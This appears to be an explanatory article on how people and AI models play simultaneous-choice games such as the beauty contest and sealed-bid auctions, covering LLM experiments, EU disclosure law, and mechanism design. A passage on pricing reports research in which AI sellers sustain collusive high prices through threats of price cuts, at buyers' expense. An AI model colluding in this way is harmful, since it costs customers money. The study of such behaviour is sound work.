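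The equilibrium requires both players to randomise. The first player should usually pick the option with their highest possible payoff, while the second should pick theirs only a third of the time. Students in the first role played closer to the equilibrium and earned more against the simpler algorithm than against the more sophisticated one. Students in the second role showed no such difference. The description was the same in both blocks, so the difference in the first role came from the algorithms themselves.

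Students in the first role also seemed to reason more deeply about the algorithms than other students did about human opponents. They may have been reacting to the word "algorithm", but they were in Trento, while the students who played other people were in Lyon. Griessinger and colleagues designed the experiments to study learning, and the comparison can't separate the effect of the description from the effects of the opponent and of differences between the two groups of students.

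### What European law requires people to hear

The EU's AI Act requires providers to design AI systems that interact directly with people so that those people know they are dealing with an AI (*Art. 50 AI Act*, ai-act-law.eu). The duty doesn't apply where this is already obvious, given the circumstances, to a person who is "reasonably well-informed, observant and circumspect", or to systems that the law authorises for detecting or investigating crimes, unless the public uses them to report one. The law firm Addleshaw Goddard summarises a further paragraph as requiring that the information be clear and come no later than the first interaction.

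These duties have applied since 2 August 2026, according to the European Commission's *Guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers of AI systems* (2026). The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the Act's rules for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028 but left the duty to inform people in place. The law firm Steptoe describes a transitional period until 2 December 2026, which covered only the separate duty to mark AI-generated content for systems already on the market.

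The law requires that people be told they are dealing with an AI, but not what the AI is trying to achieve or how well it plays. The minimum disclosure is therefore close to the bare "AI" label in the auction. A company that adds "trained to play optimally" discloses more than it must, and its customers or competitors may behave differently as a result.

The exception for obvious cases is hard to apply to anonymous opponents. Participants in the auction correctly identified the AIs about 90 percent of the time, and Ferraz and Houf point out that the descriptions still affected prices. But 67 percent of those who had faced a person also guessed that it was an AI. The high recognition rate doesn't show that people could tell the difference, because much of it came from a general tendency to guess AI.

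## What AI systems choose in the same game

People who know they are playing AIs still have to predict what the AIs will choose. Six of the students in *Humans expect rationality and cooperation from LLM opponents in strategic games* chose zero because they thought ChatGPT and Claude could work out that answer by reasoning, but in 2024 both chatbots chose 50. Later models often choose zero when they believe they are playing other AIs, but hardly ever when they believe they are playing people.

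### The same question with three kinds of opponent

In October 2025, Kyung-Hoon Kim gave the two-thirds game to 28 models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google for *LLMs Position Themselves as More Rational Than Humans*. Each model answered each of three versions of the question 50 times, for 4,200 answers in total. The versions differed only in whether the opponents were humans, "other AI models" or "AI models like you". Kim asked for the reasoning first and the number second, and didn't mention a prize or the size of the group.

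Of the 28 models, 21 typically chose clearly lower numbers against AIs than against humans. The median across these 21 was 20 against humans and 0 against both kinds of AI. The table gives the median choices of ten of the 28.

| Model | Against humans | Against other AIs | Against AIs "like you" |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 21.8 | 0 | 0 |
| o1 | 21 | 0 | 0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 21 | 0 | 0 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 16 | 0 | 0 |
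| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 20 | 9 | 7.5 |
| GPT-4o | 22 | 15 | 11 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 22 | 22 | 22 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 33 | 33 | 33 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| GPT-4.1 nano | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Only 12 of the 21 models had a median of exactly zero against other AIs. The other nine, including six of the seven Anthropic models in the group, had medians between 1 and 15. A person who expects an AI to choose zero against other AIs would be right about 13 of the 28 models: those 12 and GPT-4.1 nano. If the AI thinks it is playing against humans, the person would be right only about GPT-4.1 nano.

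Three of the older models each gave the same median whoever the opponents were, and these medians match level 0 (50), level 1 (33) and level 2 (22). *Game-theory behaviour of large language models* similarly places the models it tested between levels 0 and 1, below the people in earlier experiments.

Choosing about 20 against humans makes sense in a large group, because the winning numbers in the earlier laboratory and newspaper contests ranged from about 13 to 25.

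### The claim of self-awareness

Kim concludes that the 21 models are self-aware and consider themselves more rational than other AIs, and other AIs more rational than humans. Kim uses "self-aware" to mean able to adjust one's strategy to the type of opponent, and states that this isn't a claim about consciousness.

Even so, the evidence does not fully support the label. Undergraduates in New York chose lower numbers against economics graduate students than against classmates, which shows what they thought of the graduate students but not how they saw themselves. A model could choose 20 against people and 0 against machines simply because its training text describes people as imperfect players and machines as logical ones.

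Only the words "like you" refer to the model itself, and they made little difference. The median was the same for both kinds of AI in 13 of the 21 models, and the average fall was 1.15 points. The mean choice fell in 20 of the 21, so the effect is probably real. But "like you" also implies that everyone will reason in the same way. In that case only zero hits the target, and a player can work this out without representing itself. Describing opponents who all reason like each other but differ from the model could separate the two explanations.

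GPT-4.1 nano's answers show another problem with the measure. The model nearly always chose zero, the most rational answer on Kim's scale, but it counts as lacking self-awareness because its answer didn't vary. Kim acknowledges that the results come from a single game and may depend on the exact wording.

### Playing against students and experts

Alekseenko, Dagaev and colleagues (2025), in *Strategizing with AI*, described the opponents in more detail. They recreated 16 scenarios from five earlier experiments with people and asked five models for 50 answers to each. The opponents included first-year students, conference audiences and people who were angry or sad.

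Three of the scenarios used groups of 18 and a fraction of two thirds, and we know what people chose in the original experiments for these. The best responses in the table come from the formula that accounts for a player's own number.

| | Undergraduates in various subjects | First-year economics students | Game theory conference audience |
|---|---|---|---|
| People's average | 36.7 | 29.3 | 19.0 |
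| Best response to that average | 24.0 | 19.2 | 12.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 16.2 | 20.6 | 15.3 |
| GPT-4o | 22.0 | 26.1 | 20.5 |
| GPT-4o mini | 22.2 | 23.7 | 21.6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 14.9 | 23.3 | 7.4 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 2.8 | 15.9 | 0.7 |

All five models chose lower numbers against the conference audience than against the first-year students. Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4o lowered their numbers by 5 or 6 points, close to the 6.8-point drop in the best response. GPT-4o mini lowered its number by only 2 points, and the other two models lowered theirs by more than 15.

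Alekseenko and colleagues describe the models as more sophisticated than people because they mostly chose lower numbers than the original participants had. HSE University's *AI Overestimates How Smart People Are, According to HSE Economists* presents the same results as a weakness, saying that the models lose because they play "too smart". Neither description fits the whole table. Three of the models did choose much too low against the undergraduates in various subjects. But against the first-year economics students, four of the five chose numbers that averaged above the best response, so if anything they underestimated those students. Llama's average differed by 13 points between two groups of undergraduates, which is hard to explain as a considered judgment of either group.

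The experimenters told each model that it had the same skills, knowledge and intelligence as its opponents. A model that chose a low number against game theorists may therefore have been playing the part of a game theorist instead of predicting what one would do. Kim's simpler question is probably a better guide to what an AI will choose when it isn't playing a part.

A model's choice also depends on its size. Alekseenko and colleagues tested Llama models with between 1 billion and 405 billion parameters, the numbers adjusted during training. Against the undergraduates in various subjects, the smallest model chose 53 on average and the largest chose 17.7.

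### Missing the safe choice with two players

Two of the scenarios had only two players, so a player who chose zero could not lose. None of the 500 answers included this explanation. Against a first-year student, the models' averages ranged from 18.7 to 26, and a person could have beaten any of these averages by choosing a lower number.

Llama averaged 0.88 against someone from a conference audience. The mean and standard deviation exactly match 48 zeros and two 22s, so it seems to have chosen zero nearly every time. But its average rose to 18.7 against the student. A player who had noticed that zero can't lose would have had no reason to change, so Llama probably chose zero because it predicted that an expert would.

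People often miss this too. According to Alekseenko and colleagues, only 37 percent of Grosskopf and Nagel's conference audience chose zero.

### Recalling an answer or working one out

Textbooks, papers and websites widely report that the equilibrium of the beauty contest is zero and that people usually choose higher numbers. A model could therefore choose 0 against AIs and 20 against humans from memory. If so, we could infer little from its choices about how it would play an unfamiliar game.

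Teo (2026), in *Divergent Minds, Convergent Baselines*, argues that models do mostly rely on memory in famous games. Teo writes a person's choice as the standard solution plus a correction, δ, that comes from the limits of human reasoning:

human choice = standard solution + δ

model's choice = standard solution

A model that retrieves the solution from its training text skips the reasoning that produces δ. In a new game it has no solution to retrieve, so it should make errors of a different kind from a person's.

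Kim's results fit this account only if the "standard solution" is zero against AIs and about 20 against humans. Teo allows the benchmark to be a level-k choice when the equilibrium is an implausible prediction. But the theory rules out less when we have more freedom to choose the benchmark.

One of Teo's four proposed tests is to describe the same game in at least five ways. People's departures from the standard solution should hardly change, while answers from memory should vary with the wording. Alekseenko and colleagues had already tried something similar with three versions, including one where contestants on a television show put stones into a pot. In the scenario with undergraduates in various subjects, Claude Sonnet 4 averaged 16 or 17 in all three versions and GPT-4o averaged between 18 and 23. Gemini's averages ranged from 7 to 15 and Llama's from 0 to 7. By Teo's test, Gemini and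 Llama seem more likely to be relying on memory. However, poor reasoning can also vary with the wording, and a model could easily recognise the stones version as the beauty contest.

In *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games*, Teo (2026) tested six sizes of an open model, Qwen 2.5, from 0.5 billion to 32 billion parameters. Larger models generally chose lower numbers in the beauty contest, but only when two of the six sizes were left out. The choices of the remaining four would fall in perfectly descending order by chance one time in 24.

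The largest model, one of the two exceptions, chose 44.44 almost every time, even when Teo raised the setting that makes answers more random. Two rounds of elimination rule out everything above 44.44, so the model seems to have followed the argument for zero that far and then picked the highest number left. That choice would lose badly against Nagel's students. The other exception, the 3-billion-parameter model, averaged 0.91 when Teo compressed it heavily to save memory but about 44.5 with lighter compression, so a choice near zero can evidently come from a technical fault as well as from deep reasoning.

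Teo's main evidence for recall comes from a repeated public goods game with 20 tokens per player in each round. The largest Qwen 2.5 model contributed 1.8 to 3.3 tokens more when the game had no fixed end, as theory would suggest. But when Teo announced the final round, the model kept contributing as usual at four of the five randomness settings, although there was no future cooperation left to protect. Teo infers that the model recalls a response to the type of game and doesn't work out what its position in the game implies, but a failed attempt to reason about its position could produce the same result. Qwen 2.5 is also old and fairly small, and Teo cites a benchmark in which more capable models do stop cooperating in the last round.

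### Unfamiliar games

Zhang and Sarkar (2026), in *Level-k Distinguishable Mechanisms for Evaluating Bounded Rationality in LLMs*, tested newer models on games that are harder to solve from memory. In one variation on the 11–20 game, players name a number from 50 to 70 and receive that amount, plus a bonus of 24 for naming two less than the opponent or 8 for naming one less. Level 0 names 70, level 1 names 68, level 2 names 66, down to 50 at level 10. A model that recalled the usual solution would name one less than its opponent and miss the larger bonus.

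In another game, five players sit in a ring and earn bonuses that depend on their neighbours' numbers. The correct choices for levels 0 to 9 are 20, 17, 14, 11, 18, 15, 12, 19, 16 and 13, so a model can't get them right by subtracting the same amount at each step. The other two games are an auction in which both bidders pay, and a game in which two players each demand part of a fixed sum.

The four models were Claude Sonnet 4.6, DeepSeek v4 Pro, Gemma 4 31B and Qwen 3.6 27B. Zhang and Sarkar sometimes told the model how many steps the opponent reasons, from none to nine, and sometimes showed it only 30 of the opponent's past choices. The table gives the lowest and highest share of correct answers among the four models, using the most consistent set of past choices.

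| Game | Knew the opponent's level | Saw only past choices |
|---|---|---|
| Altered 11–20 game | 49–91% | 81–91% |
| Ring game | 41–87% | 55–66% |
| Auction | 54–93% | 10–18% |
| Demand game | 49–88% | 0.5–2.5% |

The models could evidently work through many steps of reasoning in games that were probably new to them. Claude Sonnet 4.6 has the lowest score in every row of the first column, but it was rarely off by more than one level. Its written reasoning contained correct best responses but usually stopped one step too soon.

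The models found it much harder to work out the opponent's level from its past choices, especially in the auction and the demand game. When the opponent hadn't reasoned at all, the models tended to go several steps beyond the correct answer. A model that made the same mistake in a beauty contest would choose too low a number against beginners. The models did better when they explicitly considered what the opponent expected them to do, but Sonnet 4.6 did this in only 6 percent of trials.

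Evidence from repeated play also suggests that models do more than recall. Wang, Kasenberg and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Differences in Strategic Behavior between Humans and LLMs*, had four models play 300-round games of rock-paper-scissors against simple programs with predictable habits. The textbook solution is to choose at random, which wins a third of the time. The strongest models found and exploited the programs' habits, and won more often than people had against the same programs. But they had hundreds of rounds to learn from, unlike a player in a single beauty contest.

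### Results against real people

More advanced models don't necessarily win more beauty contests against people. *BehaviorBench* (Huang, Xie and colleagues, 2026) tested 20 models in contests against recorded human choices. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-4.1 had the highest win rates, at 17 percent each. Claude Opus 5, which Anthropic released in July 2026, won 16 percent of the time, GPT 5.6 Sol won 10 percent and GPT-5.4 won 8 percent.

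A player's fair share of wins depends on the size of the group, so these win rates are more useful for comparing models with each other than with people. GPT-4.1 won about twice as often as GPT-5.4, although only GPT-5.4 reasons at length before answering. GPT-5.4 may have expected its opponents to reason further than they did, but its win rate doesn't show whether its losing numbers were too low or too high.

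In Colonel Blotto tournaments, Dagaev and colleagues found that people took all top ten places even when half the strategies came from AI models. Deeper reasoning helped only players who reached the right depth. Those who went further had no clear advantage over players who used the simplest strategies.

### When a person and the models expect different things

Suppose a person chooses 0 because they expect AIs to play the equilibrium, while the AIs think they are playing against people and choose 20. With two AIs, the average is 13.3 and the target is 8.9. The person wins because 0 is 8.9 away from the target and 20 is 11.1 away. With seven AIs, the average is 17.5 and the target is 11.7. The AIs share the prize because 20 is 8.3 away and 0 is 11.7 away. As with the chatbots that chose 50, choosing 0 beats identical opponents only if there are fewer than three of them.

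If seven opponents all choose the same number y, above zero, a person wins outright by choosing any number between y/5 and y. The table applies this to the typical choices of GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 against other AIs (0 and 9) and to the usual choice against humans (20).

| What each AI chooses | Choosing 0 against two AIs | Choosing 0 against seven AIs | Numbers that beat seven AIs |
|---|---|---|---|
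| 0 | Ties | Ties | None |
| 9 | Wins | Loses | Between 1.8 and 9 |
| 20 | Wins | Loses | Between 4 and 20 |

A person facing seven AIs therefore needs to know who the AIs think they are playing against. If the AIs know they are mostly playing against each other, many will probably choose zero or close to it. Kim's questions described opponents of only one kind, so we don't know what the same models would do in a mixed group.

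The AIs' choice of 20 is a mistake in this group, because seven of the eight players aren't human, but it would be a good choice for a single AI among seven people. If the people averaged 35.1, as the New York students did against classmates, the AI's best number would be 22.3. If they averaged 28.6, as those students did against trained economists, it would be 18.2. An AI that chose zero when the people averaged 35.1 would face a target of 20.5 and lose to anyone who chose a number from 1 to 40.

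A model that chooses 20 against people can be more rational than one that chooses 0, if rationality means making the best choice given an accurate view of the opponents. GPT-4.1 nano typically chooses 0 against everyone, like an equilibrium player. o1 also chooses 0 against AIs but about 21 against humans, like an adaptive player. In a large group of ordinary people, o1 would have a reasonable chance of winning and GPT-4.1 nano would have almost none. In a two-player game, GPT-4.1 nano would have the better chance, because the lower number always wins.

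## Designing AI systems and rules for simultaneous choice

A company that builds an AI to submit sealed bids or set prices has to decide how the AI should predict what the people it faces will do. Whoever runs the auction or market can choose rules that make such predictions unnecessary for both people and AIs.

### Three policies for the AI

An AI can play an equilibrium strategy, play adaptively, or play safe by choosing the option with the best guaranteed result.

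The students who played against ChatGPT and Claude chose 23 on average, compared with 29 against other students. They played in groups of three. If one AI joined a large crowd that behaved the same way, the target would be 19.3 when the people thought they were playing against people, and 15.3 when they thought they were playing against AIs.

| The AI's policy | Its number | Misses a target of 19.3 by | Misses a target of 15.3 by |
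|---|---|---|---|
| Equilibrium | 0 | 19.3 | 15.3 |
| Adaptive, trained on people playing people | 19.3 | 0 | 4 |
| Adaptive, trained on people playing AIs | 15.3 | 4 | 0 |

The equilibrium player has almost no chance of winning in either case. Even a guess that missed by 4 would probably lose, because someone in a large crowd is likely to be closer. This is why *Humans expect rationality and cooperation from LLM opponents in strategic games* warns designers against relying on data from games between people.

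This problem arose with the AIs in Ferraz and Houf's auction, which had learned from pairs of people. A typical participant who faced a person raised their own bid while already ahead about once a round, but those who faced an AI did so about ten times more. The AIs replied more slowly, which left more time to click and may explain part of the difference.

Playing safe gives no guidance in a beauty contest with three or more players, because every number can lose. It is more useful in matching pennies, where the equilibrium choice is to randomise evenly, and an AI that does so breaks even on average whatever its opponent does. However, that AI can't exploit a predictable opponent. If a person shows heads 60 percent of the time, an adaptive AI that wins when the coins match can win 60 percent of the rounds by always showing heads. But if the person notices and switches to tails, the AI loses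 every round until it adapts.

An adaptive AI exploits people's habits, and anyone who can anticipate its predictions can exploit the AI. Playing an equilibrium strategy protects a player from exploitation in a two-player zero-sum game, but not in a large beauty contest.

A designer can combine the policies by letting the AI adapt within fixed limits, such as never bidding more than an item is worth to the AI's owner. Such limits protect the owner but not the people whose habits the AI has learned. A company whose AI bids against the company's own customers may want to limit how much the AI exploits them.

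### Pricing alongside people

When sellers repeatedly set prices at the same time, the policy that is best for them can be bad for buyers. Collina, Arunachaleswaran and Jagadeesan (2025), in *Breaking Algorithmic Collusion in Human-AI Ecosystems*, modelled a market in which the cheapest seller gets all the customers. Prices range from 0 to 1 and the product costs nothing to make, so competition in a single round pushes the price to about zero.

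AIs that play the game repeatedly can keep the price at 1 by threatening to cut their prices if anyone charges less. With five sellers, each earns 0.2 a round if they all charge 1. Suppose they all cut their price to 0.2 for good once anyone charges less than 1. A seller who undercuts the others gains in that round, but afterwards it can earn only just under 0.2 a round by undercutting them again, which is no better than if everyone had kept charging 1.

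When a person replaces one of the AIs, Collina and colleagues assume that the person follows some simple rule that, over many rounds, earns nearly as much as the best single price would have. Such a person soon tries a price below 1, which triggers the threat, and the market price falls to about 0.2.

AIs can use cleverer threats, but these don't help much in a large market. If the person replaces a seller whose profit was no higher than the median, the average price among N sellers cannot stay above roughly

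(1 + ln N) / N

This is 0.52 with five sellers, 0.33 with ten and 0.06 with a hundred. If M people take over, the limit is M/e^(M − 1), whichever sellers they replace. That limit is 0.41 for three people and 0.09 for five.

These limits on how much of a high price remains after one person joins the market apply when the AIs keep their existing equilibrium strategies, which lets that person bring prices down. Collina and colleagues also show that AIs that know which sellers are human, and adjust to them, can keep the price high however many sellers there are, protecting the sellers at the buyers' expense.

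Laboratory experiments have found both higher and lower prices when pricing algorithms are involved. Normann and Sternberg, in *Human-algorithm interaction*, used an algorithm that plays a version of tit-for-tat. Prices were significantly higher when it ran one of three firms than when people ran all three. Normann, Rulié and colleagues (2025), in *Delegate Pricing Decisions to an Algorithm?*, used a self-taught algorithm that charges the full monopoly price when it plays against itself. Some participants could let it set their prices, and others received recommendations that they could override. In both cases, prices were lower than when people set them without an algorithm.

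An algorithm that colludes with copies of itself doesn't necessarily raise prices once people are involved. Evidence from real markets can't yet settle this for language models. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026) notes that companies began using them for pricing too recently for there to be public data at any scale.

### Auctions that remove the guess

In a sealed-bid auction, bidders submit bids without seeing each other's, and the highest bidder wins. The winner pays their own bid in a first-price auction and the second-highest bid in a second-price auction.

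Suppose a person bids against an AI for an item worth 100 to the person, and thinks the AI will bid either 60 or 90. Bids are whole numbers.

| The person's bid | Gain if the AI bids 60 | Gain if the AI bids 90 |
|---|---|---|
| First-price, 61 | 39 | 0 |
| First-price, 91 | 9 | 9 |
| Second-price, 100 | 40 | 10 |

In the first-price auction, the person should bid 61 if the chance that the AI bids 60 is greater than 9/39, or about 23 percent, and 91 otherwise. The person therefore has to estimate how likely the AI is to bid 60. Someone who wrongly expects a bid of 90 pays 30 more than necessary, and someone who wrongly expects 60 loses the item and misses a profit of 9.

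In the second-price auction, the person should bid 100 whatever the AI does. Their bid determines only whether they win, because the AI's bid sets the price. Bidding 80 makes no difference against an AI that bids 60, but loses the item to one that bids 90. Bidding 120 changes the result only if the AI bids between 100 and 120, and then the person wins and pays more than the item is worth.

The AI doesn't have to predict the person either. An equilibrium player, an adaptive player and a safe player can all bid what the item is worth to them, so the choice among the three policies no longer matters.

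Bidders in a second-price auction can ignore how their rivals reason only if they know what the item is worth to them. When companies bid for the right to drill for oil, the oil is worth about the same to all of them, but each has only its own estimate. The company with the most optimistic estimate tends to win and pay too much, which economists call the winner's curse. A rival's bid contains information about the oil's value, so a bidder has to think about how the rival reasons.

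### Bidders who reason a few steps

*Level-k Auctions* (Crawford and Iriberri, 2007) applies the level-k model to both kinds of auction. A level-0 bidder either bids at random or bids what their own information suggests the item is worth.

In a second-price auction where bidders know their own values, players at every level from 1 up bid their own value. A level-1 player and a level-5 player have different beliefs about the AI, but both bid this way.

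In a first-price auction, a player's best bid depends on what they expect the rival to bid. Suppose there are two bidders, and each one's value is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100. A level-1 player who values the item at 100 thinks the rival bids at random, so a bid of b wins with probability b/100 and gains (100 − b) × b/100 on average, which is highest at 50. A level-2 player with the same value expects the rival to bid half its value, or anything from 0 to 50, and also does best by bidding 50. An equilibrium player bids 50 too. When values are spread less evenly, level-1 and level-2 players can bid more or less than equilibrium players.

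In an auction where the item is worth the same to everyone, a level-1 player, who thinks that rivals bid at random, infers nothing about the item's value from winning and so tends to fall for the winner's curse. A level-2 player expects rivals to bid too much. Beating them would suggest that their estimates were low, so this player tends to bid below equilibrium. Crawford and Iriberri found that a mixture of levels, with level 1 the most common, fitted the behavior of inexperienced bidders in these auctions better than equilibrium did.

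Rasooly (2022), in *Going... going... wrong*, argues that earlier auction experiments in which bidders know their own values were poor tests of the level-k model. Most used evenly spread values, for which level-k and equilibrium predict the same bids. Rasooly looked for simple auctions where the predictions differ and chose one in which all bidders pay their bids, whether or not they win.

Suppose two bidders in this auction have whole-number values from 0 to 100. A level-1 player thinks the rival is equally likely to bid any number in that range. Raising the bid by 1 costs 1 but adds only a 1-in-101 chance of winning an item worth at most 100, an expected gain of less than 1, so the player bids zero. A level-2 player bids 1 to beat that, and a level-3 player bids 2. In equilibrium, a player who values the item at 100 bids about 50.

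People's bids were far above the predictions for levels 1 to 3 and closer to equilibrium. The model matched these bids only at levels of about 30 to 35, which nobody believes people can reach. These levels were also almost unrelated to the same people's levels in the 11–20 game. Hardly anyone explained their bids by what rivals might be thinking.

An AI that applied the levels from a beauty contest to this auction would predict bids of 0, 1 or 2 and lose to nearly everyone who wanted the item. It would do better to learn from bids in the same kind of auction, ideally from people who knew they faced an AI.

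### Rules that make the best choice obvious

A second-price auction removes the need to guess what others will bid only if people realise they should bid what the item is worth to them, and many don't. *Obviously Strategy-Proof Mechanisms* (Li, 2017) explains why by comparing it with a clock auction, in which the price rises until only one bidder is left.

Suppose the item is worth $10 to a bidder. While the clock price is below $10, quitting gains nothing, and staying until $10 can't lead to a loss. Once the price is above $10, the bidder loses nothing by quitting and can't profit by staying. At each point, the best possible result of a mistake is no better than the worst possible result of the right choice. Li calls a strategy obviously dominant if it passes this test, and a set of rules obviously strategy-proof if everyone has such a strategy.

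The sealed version fails the test. A bidder who bids $11 might win the item for $6, while one who bids $10 might win nothing, so $11 can look better. To see that it isn't, the bidder has to compare the two bids against each possible rival bid. If the highest rival bid is $6, both bids win and pay $6. The results differ only if the highest rival bid is between $10 and $11, and then the $11 bid wins at a price above what the item is worth to the bidder.

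Li tested the idea with 144 Ohio State University students in groups of four. For each auction, Li measured the gap between the second-highest bid and the second-highest value, which would be zero if everyone played perfectly.

| | Sealed second-price | Clock |
|---|---|---|
| Standard auction, rounds 1–5 | $8.04 | $3.19 |
| Standard auction, rounds 6–10 | $4.99 | $1.77 |
| Unfamiliar auction, rounds 1–5 | $3.99 | $1.83 |
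| Unfamiliar auction, rounds 6–10 | $3.69 | $1.29 |

With perfect play, the winner would have made about $4 on average, so the typical error in the sealed auction was larger than the profit at stake. The unfamiliar auctions added a random amount to the price because people might have known clock auctions better. But the clock also showed how many bidders were left, which the sealed version couldn't do, so some of the clock's advantage may come from this information.

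A third comparison avoids that problem. In each game, four students shared out four prizes of different cash values, in an order set by a random score. In one version, they all submitted rankings and a computer assigned the prizes. In the other, they took turns picking. Nobody can gain by ranking a smaller prize above a larger one, yet 36 percent of the ranking games ended differently than they would have with perfect play, compared with 7 percent of the turn-taking games. When Li repeated this with 404 new students, a single round and prizes worth twelve times as much, the shares were 40 and 8 percent.

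People make the same mistake when much more is at stake. Medical graduates in the United States rank the hospitals where they want to train, and the matching programme advises them to submit their true order of preference. The chance that an applicant could gain by submitting a different order is about 1 in 10,000. Even so, *Designing Simple Mechanisms* (2024) cites a survey in which 17 percent of applicants said they had done this. In an experiment with the same procedure, 23 percent of medical students submitted an order that was not their true one.

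Telling people the best strategy helps, but many still don't follow it. In *The net effect of advice on strategy-proof mechanisms*, Masuda, Mikami and colleagues (2020) studied an auction for several items that works on the same principle as the second-price auction. They told some bidders that bidding their true values was best, which raised the share who did so from 20 to 47 percent.

None of these mistakes comes from doubt about whether the others are rational, because the best choice is the same whoever they are. Telling people more about an AI opponent therefore can't correct these mistakes. A clock auction can prevent many of them, but it gives up simultaneous choice. Li proves that a well-known method of trading items such as houses without money has no obvious version when three or more people take part.

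Bidders also have to trust the auctioneer. If a person bids 100 in a sealed second-price auction and the AI bids 60, a dishonest auctioneer can invent a rival bid of 99 and charge the person 99 instead of 60. *Credible Mechanisms* (Akbarpour and Li, 2018) examines which auctions give the auctioneer no reason to break the rules in ways that no single bidder could detect. Among the auctions it considers, the first-price auction is the only sealed format that meets this condition. The rising-price auction is the only one that meets it and also lets bidders ignore their rivals' strategies.

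An online platform that sells items and also runs AI bidders could produce a convincing rival bid especially easily. Under a second-price rule, people bidding on such a platform would no longer need to predict the AI's bid, but they would have to trust the platform not to use the AI to push up the price.

### Markets where people expect algorithms

Trading experiments are more like real markets, although traders place orders continuously rather than simultaneously. In *Bubbles in hybrid markets* (Farjam and Kirchkamp, 2018), groups of six traded an asset for 15 rounds. The asset paid its owner an average of 24 units a round, so it was worth 360 at the start and 24 less after each round. Participants had a table of these values, but in such experiments prices usually climb well above them and then crash.

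Farjam and Kirchkamp compared 144 traders in markets of six. All of them first saw a word cloud of how earlier participants thought an algorithm would trade. Half then learned that all six traders in their market were human, and the other half learned that one might be an algorithm. None of the traders was an algorithm, so the two groups differed only in what they expected.

Bubbles were clearly smaller when people thought an algorithm might be trading. Farjam and Kirchkamp told them that another participant would receive any algorithm's earnings, so the effect can't come from people caring less about money that goes to nobody. The participants were all men, mostly students, and there were only 12 markets of each kind.

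The traders may have expected an algorithm to be more rational, or may have found trading less exciting when a machine might be involved. Farjam and Kirchkamp can't tell which, but they cite an experiment by Stephen Cheung, Morten Hedegaard and Stefan Palan that supports the first explanation. In that experiment, bubbles were smaller when the experimenters reminded traders that everyone else had also answered questions about how to trade rationally.

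Real robots don't necessarily have the same effect. *Humans in Charge of Trading Robots* (Asparouhova, Bossaerts and colleagues, 2024) describes the results of earlier experiments as mixed. In the new experiment, participants chose robots to trade for them and, according to the University of Melbourne's *Human-robot interaction in financial markets*, could start, stop and replace them while also trading by hand. Bubbles were as large and as frequent as with manual trading alone, and early rounds also had sudden crashes and price jumps. A trader who knows that other participants control the robots has little reason to expect the robots to be more rational than those participants.

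### What to tell people about the AI

*Humans expect rationality and cooperation from LLM opponents in strategic games* suggests that designers could guide people's behaviour by using their belief that AIs are sophisticated or cooperative. Farjam and Kirchkamp similarly suggest reminding traders that algorithms share the market. If that reduces bubbles, it would benefit traders who would otherwise have bought at peak prices.

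The same kind of statement can also cost people money if they believe it. Suppose the seller in the first-price auction for an item worth 100 describes the AI as highly rational, so the person expects it to bid 90 instead of 60 and bids 91. If the AI in fact bids 60, the person could have won with 61, and the description has earned the seller an extra 30. In a second-price auction, the person bids 100 and pays 60 under either description, so the seller gains nothing by exaggerating.

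The owner of a competing AI may prefer a description that makes people bid less, as "trained to play optimally" did in Ferraz and Houf's auction. The EU's duty of disclosure wouldn't require the owner to say how well the AI played.

Describing an AI as cooperative can reassure people in a weakest-link game but tempt them to exploit it in a prisoner's dilemma. Among sellers, "cooperative" can mean that the AI won't undercut anyone who keeps prices high, which harms customers.

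A platform can also influence beliefs by choosing which other players people see. Ebrahimi, Ilami and colleagues (2026), in *The Architecture of Illusion*, add this to the cognitive hierarchy model. A level-k player's belief about the share of players at a lower level h is proportional to

p^(k − h) × f(h)

where f(h) is the true share. If p is 1, players see all the lower levels in their true proportions. If p is smaller, they mostly see players who reason nearly as far as they do, and they overestimate how far others reason.

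If players take 1.5 steps on average and p is 0.5, a level-3 player thinks that 53 percent of the others are at level 2, instead of 31 percent, and chooses 20.6 in a large beauty contest instead of 23.9. Ebrahimi and colleagues conclude that a platform that wants stable results in such games should show people all the other players, but that a platform that wants more effort in a competition, where people try harder if they expect strong rivals, can gain by hiding the weaker ones. Like the original cognitive hierarchy model, this one can't describe people who think an AI is cleverer than they are.

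### Testing the description and the system separately

A company that introduces a better AI and a new description of it at the same time can't tell which changed people's behaviour. A trial should vary the two separately, as Ferraz and Houf did.

When people choose only once, the AI's policy can't affect what they choose, so the experimenter can test every policy on one set of human choices. The experimenter can give different groups different descriptions of the AI, record their choices, and then calculate how an equilibrium player, an adaptive player or any other AI would have done against them.

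When people play repeatedly and see results, the AI's earlier choices do affect them, and the trial needs a group for every combination:

| | AI that plays the equilibrium | AI that adapts to people |
|---|---|---|
| "An AI" | Group 1 | Group 2 |
| "An AI that may have been trained to predict people" | Group 3 | Group 4 |

Comparing the rows shows the effect of the description, and comparing the columns shows the effect of the AI's play. The second description uses the word "may" so that it is true in both columns, and the experimenter can ensure this by drawing the AI at random.

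The trial should also avoid the weaknesses of earlier experiments. Each participant should get a randomly assigned description and state their expectations before seeing any results. If people play against both humans and AIs, half should play the AIs first. A beauty contest needs groups of more than four, so that choosing zero can't succeed merely because the AIs all give the same answer.

### Whether experience corrects wrong beliefs

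One objection to this care is that people will soon learn how an AI plays, so its description will matter only at first. Some evidence supports this. Nagel's players moved towards zero within four rounds. In Ferraz and Houf's auction, the typical first-round price was about 75 against an AI and 47 between people, but by the third or fourth round prices against the AIs had fallen below those between people.

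However, people don't always learn enough. Li's bidders saw all the bids after every round, which is more than most real bidders see. Their errors in the standard sealed auction shrank, but in rounds 6 to 10 they were still larger than the errors in the clock auction in rounds 1 to 5. In the unfamiliar sealed auction, errors did not shrink significantly.

Bidders outside the laboratory usually learn less, because they seldom find out what an item was worth to their rivals. Experience can even teach people to bid worse. Crawford and Iriberri describe an experiment by Tibor Neugebauer and Reinhard Selten in which people bid against computers that bid at random. At first, more participants bid too little than too much. Overbidding seems to have developed later, and it depended heavily on whether participants saw the highest rival bid.

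People may also never find out whom they are playing against. Farjam and Kirchkamp told 72 traders that an algorithm might be present. After two full markets, 13 of them wrongly thought that one had been.

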